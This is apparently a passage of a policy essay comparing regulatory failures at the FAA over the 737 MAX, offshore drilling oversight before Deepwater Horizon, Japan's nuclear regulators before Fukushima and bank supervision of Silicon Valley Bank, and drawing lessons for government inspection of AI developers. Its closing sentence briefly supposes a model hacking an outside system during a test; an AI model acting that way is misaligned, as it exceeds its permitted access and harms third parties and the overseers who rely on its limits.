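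The case for capture is stronger here than in most of Carpenter and Moss's examples, because there is evidence of what industry wanted. In 2012 an advisory committee recommended changes that led the FAA to expand its delegation programme. One of its co-chairs was the Boeing employee who advised the company's representatives. The other was an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, who left in 2013 for the aerospace industry's trade association and returned in 2017 to run aviation safety at the FAA. However, Congress had ordered the agency to review certification with industry, so some of the pressure was political. Delegation also saved the FAA from hiring hundreds of engineers, so it would have been attractive even without lobbying.

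### From MCAS to the door plug

In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require the FAA to approve individual representatives at the largest manufacturers and to review critical design assumptions itself before delegating related tasks. The law also bars companies from interfering with the representatives' work. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General doubted that the agency's structure could identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing.

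On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel in the factory for a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, mainly blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It also criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated faults in Boeing's production. The reforms had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but this failure arose in manufacturing, after the design had been approved.

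The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too "hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. In 2015 the inspector general had found that the agency's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems, and in 2017 three unions representing FAA staff warned that spot checks after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe features. In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were still not effective.

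The FAA has been more willing to use its powers since the door plug failure. It capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations that included pressing a Boeing representative to approve an aircraft that did not meet the rules, so that the company could deliver on time. The representative refused, which is some evidence that the new protections help, although the pressure continued more than three years after Congress banned it. That same month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some of its own aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's inspectors. This should at least allow a comparison between the two.

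Governments may be tempted to delegate AI inspection in a similar way. The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to have internal teams check their models, and a government short of examiners could easily start to treat those teams' findings as its own. If so, it should approve each team member, give each a named official to call, and require them to report specified concerns even if their managers disagree. Deciding which tasks the government should keep would be harder. The FAA was supposed to keep whatever was new, but in a frontier model nearly everything worth inspecting is new. It would be much safer to delegate checks that a developer has kept its logs or published the right documents than judgements about dangerous capabilities.

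### Sixty inspectors for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The number of inspectors had barely changed since 1985, while the number of producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet had risen from 65 to 602.

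What inspectors checked on this rig mattered more than how often they visited. The Associated Press' *Federal Inspections on Oil Rig Not as Claimed* reports that officials had claimed monthly inspections but counted only 83 in the rig's 104 months in the Gulf, a figure they later raised to 88. By the later count, inspectors missed about one visit in six, but they still came far more often than most regulators visit the sites they oversee. The AP had also found that MMS let the rig operate without required documents about the kind of accident that happened. The type of valve that failed had broken down repeatedly at other wells after MMS relaxed its testing rules.

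The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. MMS did not require this test or tell companies how to interpret it, so an inspector could have checked every rule and still missed the danger. A 2010 departmental review found that nearly half of the inspectors surveyed thought they had too little training. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the president's inquiry into the spill, said in KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) that the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules.

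In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general also reported that staff at an MMS office in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from oil companies, though the findings were not about this rig. One inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company, and found no violations. Most of the gifts dated from before 2007, and the practice seems to have declined after that.

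The Minerals Management Service (MMS) enforced safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. The inquiry blamed this combination of duties for much of the agency's weakness, because presidents and members of Congress of both parties cared more about production and revenue than safety. It also found that the White House had opposed MMS's 2003 attempt to get better safety data from companies.

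Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, is less convinced that industry had captured MMS. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, he argued that the agency was mostly doing what politicians and the public wanted at the time, which was to produce more oil. His explanation fits the events of 2003 well. It suggests that even honest inspectors would have been enforcing weak rules, though it does not excuse the inspector with the four clean reports.

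### Splitting the agency

The government reformed MMS before it had finished investigating what went wrong. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, MMS had roughly 1,600 workers, and the government broke it up one month after the spill began. The Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* dates the order to 19 May 2010. President Obama created the inquiry two days later, on 21 May.

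The order moved revenue collection to an office under a different assistant secretary. It put leasing and safety in separate bureaus, but both still reported to a single assistant secretary. In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling went further, recommending an independent safety agency with enough money and expertise to keep pace with the industry. It also proposed paying enough to attract first-rate technical staff. Congress let the department pay some specialists more but never created the independent agency.

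The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began reviewing the reorganisation soon afterwards. It had already put the department's oil and gas work on its list of high-risk programmes in 2011. In early 2014 it found that the department still had trouble hiring and keeping engineers and inspectors, largely because companies paid more. In 2016 it reported that the safety bureau's restructuring "has not addressed long-standing oversight deficiencies". The bureau still used investigation procedures from before the spill.

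The Gulf has had no comparable spill since 2010, but this is weak evidence that the new bureaus work better, because it had none for decades before that spill either. The GAO's criticisms are about how the safety bureau was run, and its inspectors could have become more competent even if it was run badly. The clearest lesson for AI is that separating CAISI's testing from its promotion of American developers would not by itself give the testers the people or procedures they need.

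### Regulators on loan in Japan

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, the first in its history, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

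The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had roughly 800 staff, some of whom dealt with gas, electricity or mines. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's posts every two or three years, as they do in much of the Japanese civil service. If an agency rotates everyone after three years, its staff have been in their jobs for an average of 18 months, whereas TEPCO's engineers could spend a career on the same reactors. An official who was strict with a utility might also soon work for people whose job was to help it.

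Kurokawa's commission found that the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. They also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company gave regulators that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

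The commission of inquiry also found direct evidence that regulators deferred to the utilities. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had decided in the 1990s that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of power, and it asked the utilities to write the justification. Regulators also failed to pass on American measures, introduced after the September 2001 attacks, for keeping a reactor cool when its normal systems fail. The commission of inquiry thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

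This was capture by most definitions, although the commission also blamed a lack of expertise. Capture and lack of expertise are hard to separate here, because officials who could not judge a tsunami study had to rely on someone else, and TEPCO was the obvious choice. McCarty's model predicts a similar result without any collusion.

### A rule against going back

Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Five commissioners run it, and no minister can direct their decisions on safety. It began with fewer than 500 staff and reached about 1,000 in 2014, when it absorbed a government-funded technical organisation. The law that created it contains a "no-return rule", which stops the authority's staff from moving to parts of government that promote nuclear power, though the rule allowed exceptions during the first five years.

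The rule is a cooling-off period between two public bodies that never expires. It removes one reason for officials to please the ministry, but it also narrows their careers. Someone who joins the authority at 30 and dislikes it at 35 has fewer places to go than other civil servants. The rule does not restrict moves from the ministry to the authority. By July 2022, officials who had come from the economy ministry held the three most senior posts in the authority's secretariat. They could not go back, but they might still share their former colleagues' outlook.

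Later that year a citizens' group published documents showing that secretariat staff had discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the ministry before the commissioners took up the subject. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for new rules on old reactors. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against them because he saw no scientific or safety reason for the change. The public vote was an improvement because anyone could read his objection.

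The authority has also made decisions that hurt utilities. It barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant between 2021 and 2023 because of security failures. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, for a reactor at Tsuruga that may stand above an active fault. The authority is plainly less deferential than the agency it replaced, which would probably not have made either decision. A strict regulator is not always right, though, and Japan burned a lot of imported coal and gas while reactors stood idle.

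Like the old Japanese officials, the AI Office's contract agents have to move on, since they can hold that kind of post for six years at most. Unlike those officials, they were hired for a specialism. The Japanese case suggests that the office should worry about where these agents go next inside the Commission, as well as about jobs at developers. An official who hopes to move to a department that is trying to attract AI investment may not want a reputation for obstructing it.

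### Thirty-one warnings to Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Customers had withdrawn $42 billion the day before and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure. He blamed the bank's managers first, but he also criticized the Federal Reserve with unusual frankness.

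The bank's supervisors had seen many of its weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it would cope with a loss of funding, yet they still rated its liquidity satisfactory. They noticed problems with how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They also intended to lower its rating for interest rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they did. In August 2022 they began to prepare an enforcement agreement on other weaknesses, which was still a draft more than seven months later.

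Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 per cent, so each supervisor had on average about 41 per cent more assets to watch. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew much faster, from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. That growth moved it into a group of larger banks with a different supervisory team and stricter standards. The new team took more than a year to produce its first full ratings, so the bank's supervision was least settled when its risks were changing most.

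The delays also had a political cause. A 2018 law relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and the Federal Reserve's leaders relaxed them further in 2019. Supervisors told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, though no written policy required this. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, denied that his approach had weakened supervision. The bank's chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to relax the rules, and he sat on the board of the regional Federal Reserve Bank that supervised his company. But directors of those banks have no part in supervision, and the review did not find that he had influenced it.

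Understaffing seems to have mattered more at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank and had a different supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC's own review found that, since 2020, an average of about 40 per cent of the posts for supervising large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Examiners repeatedly delayed or cancelled work on Signature. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had done enough work to write 31 findings, and more staff would not necessarily have helped.

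### Supervision since 2023

Barr promised faster and more forceful supervision. By the first half of 2024, only about a third of large American banks had satisfactory ratings in every category. That November, the GAO still found weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation decided when to escalate a concern.

The political direction changed again when Michelle Bowman became vice chair for supervision in June 2025. She thought it odd that so many banks with plenty of capital had poor ratings. That autumn the Federal Reserve made it easier for a large bank to count as well managed, and she told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of procedures and documents. She also planned to cut the supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30 per cent, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. Most examiners work for the regional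 Reserve Banks, so the plan would not cut the number of examiners by 30 per cent.

Bowman had a point about procedures, because a long list of minor findings can hide a serious one. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings, for example, were about governance and documentation. But Barr thought supervisors had waited too long for proof, and asking them to show that a risk is serious before they act could make them wait longer. The statistical studies of banks suggest that any harm from the cuts may not appear until a recession.

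An AI inspectorate could avoid some of this delay by setting deadlines for itself. For example, a serious finding that a developer has not fixed in 90 days could go automatically to a senior official, who would have to act or record a reason for waiting. The official could still choose leniency, but not by leaving a draft unfinished.

### Five causes compared

The ratings in the table are judgements about how strongly the evidence supports each cause.

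| Cause | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon | Fukushima | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Strong: 45 staff for about 1,500 company representatives | Strong: 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities | Weak: expertise was the greater shortage | Some: fewer supervisors for a growing industry |
| Too little skill | Strong: six senior engineers | Strong: poor training and little in-house expertise | Strong: frequent rotation | Some: slow to grasp the bank's risks |
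| Industry influence | Strong: pressure on representatives, managers who sided with Boeing | Some: gifts and job talks at one office | Strong: utilities helped to justify weak rules | Weak in supervision, stronger on the 2018 law |
| Political direction | Some: Congress ordered a review of certification with industry | Strong: production and revenue came first | Strong: the regulator sat in a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Some: pressure to reduce the burden on banks |
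| Unwillingness to use powers | Strong: small fines, no grounding after the first crash | Some: the rules themselves were weak | Strong: no order to prepare for a tsunami | Strong: 31 findings, no enforcement in time |
| Sources | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure | KUNC; Associated Press; Carrigan | Kurokawa's commission | Barr's review |

Reluctance to act appears in every column, but it is partly a result of the other causes. An FAA engineer who expects a manager to side with Boeing has little reason to object, and a bank examiner who is unsure of the evidence will want more time to gather it. Telling inspectors to be bolder would do little about either problem. The FAA's experience also shows that staff numbers and delegation affect each other, because an agency with too few engineers delegates more work and then has fewer people who understand that work.

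### What inquiries miss

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so investigators mostly see agencies that failed. Suppose that 80 of 100 regulators are short of staff, that staffing has no effect on disasters, and that five regulators each have a disaster. About four of the five inquiries would still find a shortage of staff, and each of those would probably recommend hiring. To learn whether staffing mattered, someone would have to compare the disaster rate among the 20 well-staffed regulators with the rate among the other 80.

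The Boeing case suggests that what a regulator delegates may matter more than how much. The FAA delegated 79 of 91 tasks to Boeing, but extensive delegation was not unique to that case. Four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Yet American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The committee investigated only Boeing's delegation programme, so it could not say what the other manufacturers did differently. The international team found that the FAA had let Boeing approve some of the plans for showing that the MAX met the rules, which did not seem to be common elsewhere.

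Japan offers an even closer comparison, because the same weak agency regulated both the Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plants. Onagawa was nearer to the centre of the earthquake, and a wave of about 13 metres struck it. It shut down safely, largely because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. Weak regulation left that decision to the companies, and Tohoku Electric decided well. A government that relies on AI developers' good judgement may be similarly lucky with some of them.

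Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators know which of the findings about a failed bank mattered, but its examiners had 31 to consider, and other banks with long lists survived. If an inspectorate has 200 open warnings and one precedes a disaster, investigators will ask why nobody acted on that one. A fairer test is whether staff could have picked it out at the time, and how much work it would have taken to act on every warning that looked equally bad. The FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes passes that test easily, because hardly any other warning officials received can have looked as alarming.

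Investigators have their own interests too. Barr was reviewing an institution he helped to lead, and he directed some of his criticism at his predecessor's policies. Bowman complained in 2023 that a single member of the Federal Reserve's board had prepared the review. In a foreword to the English edition of his report, Kurokawa attributed the accident to habits of Japanese culture such as "reflexive obedience". That explanation is hard to turn into a reform, and some critics replied that it spared the individuals who had made the decisions.

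The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling warned against "fighting the last war" by repairing only the faults that one disaster revealed. The door plug failure shows how easily this happens even when the repairs are sensible. AI investigators could reduce this risk by studying near misses and comparing them with cases that went well. For example, after a model hacks an outside system, they could also visit a developer whose model stayed within its limits in a similar test, and ask what its staff and the inspectors had done differently.
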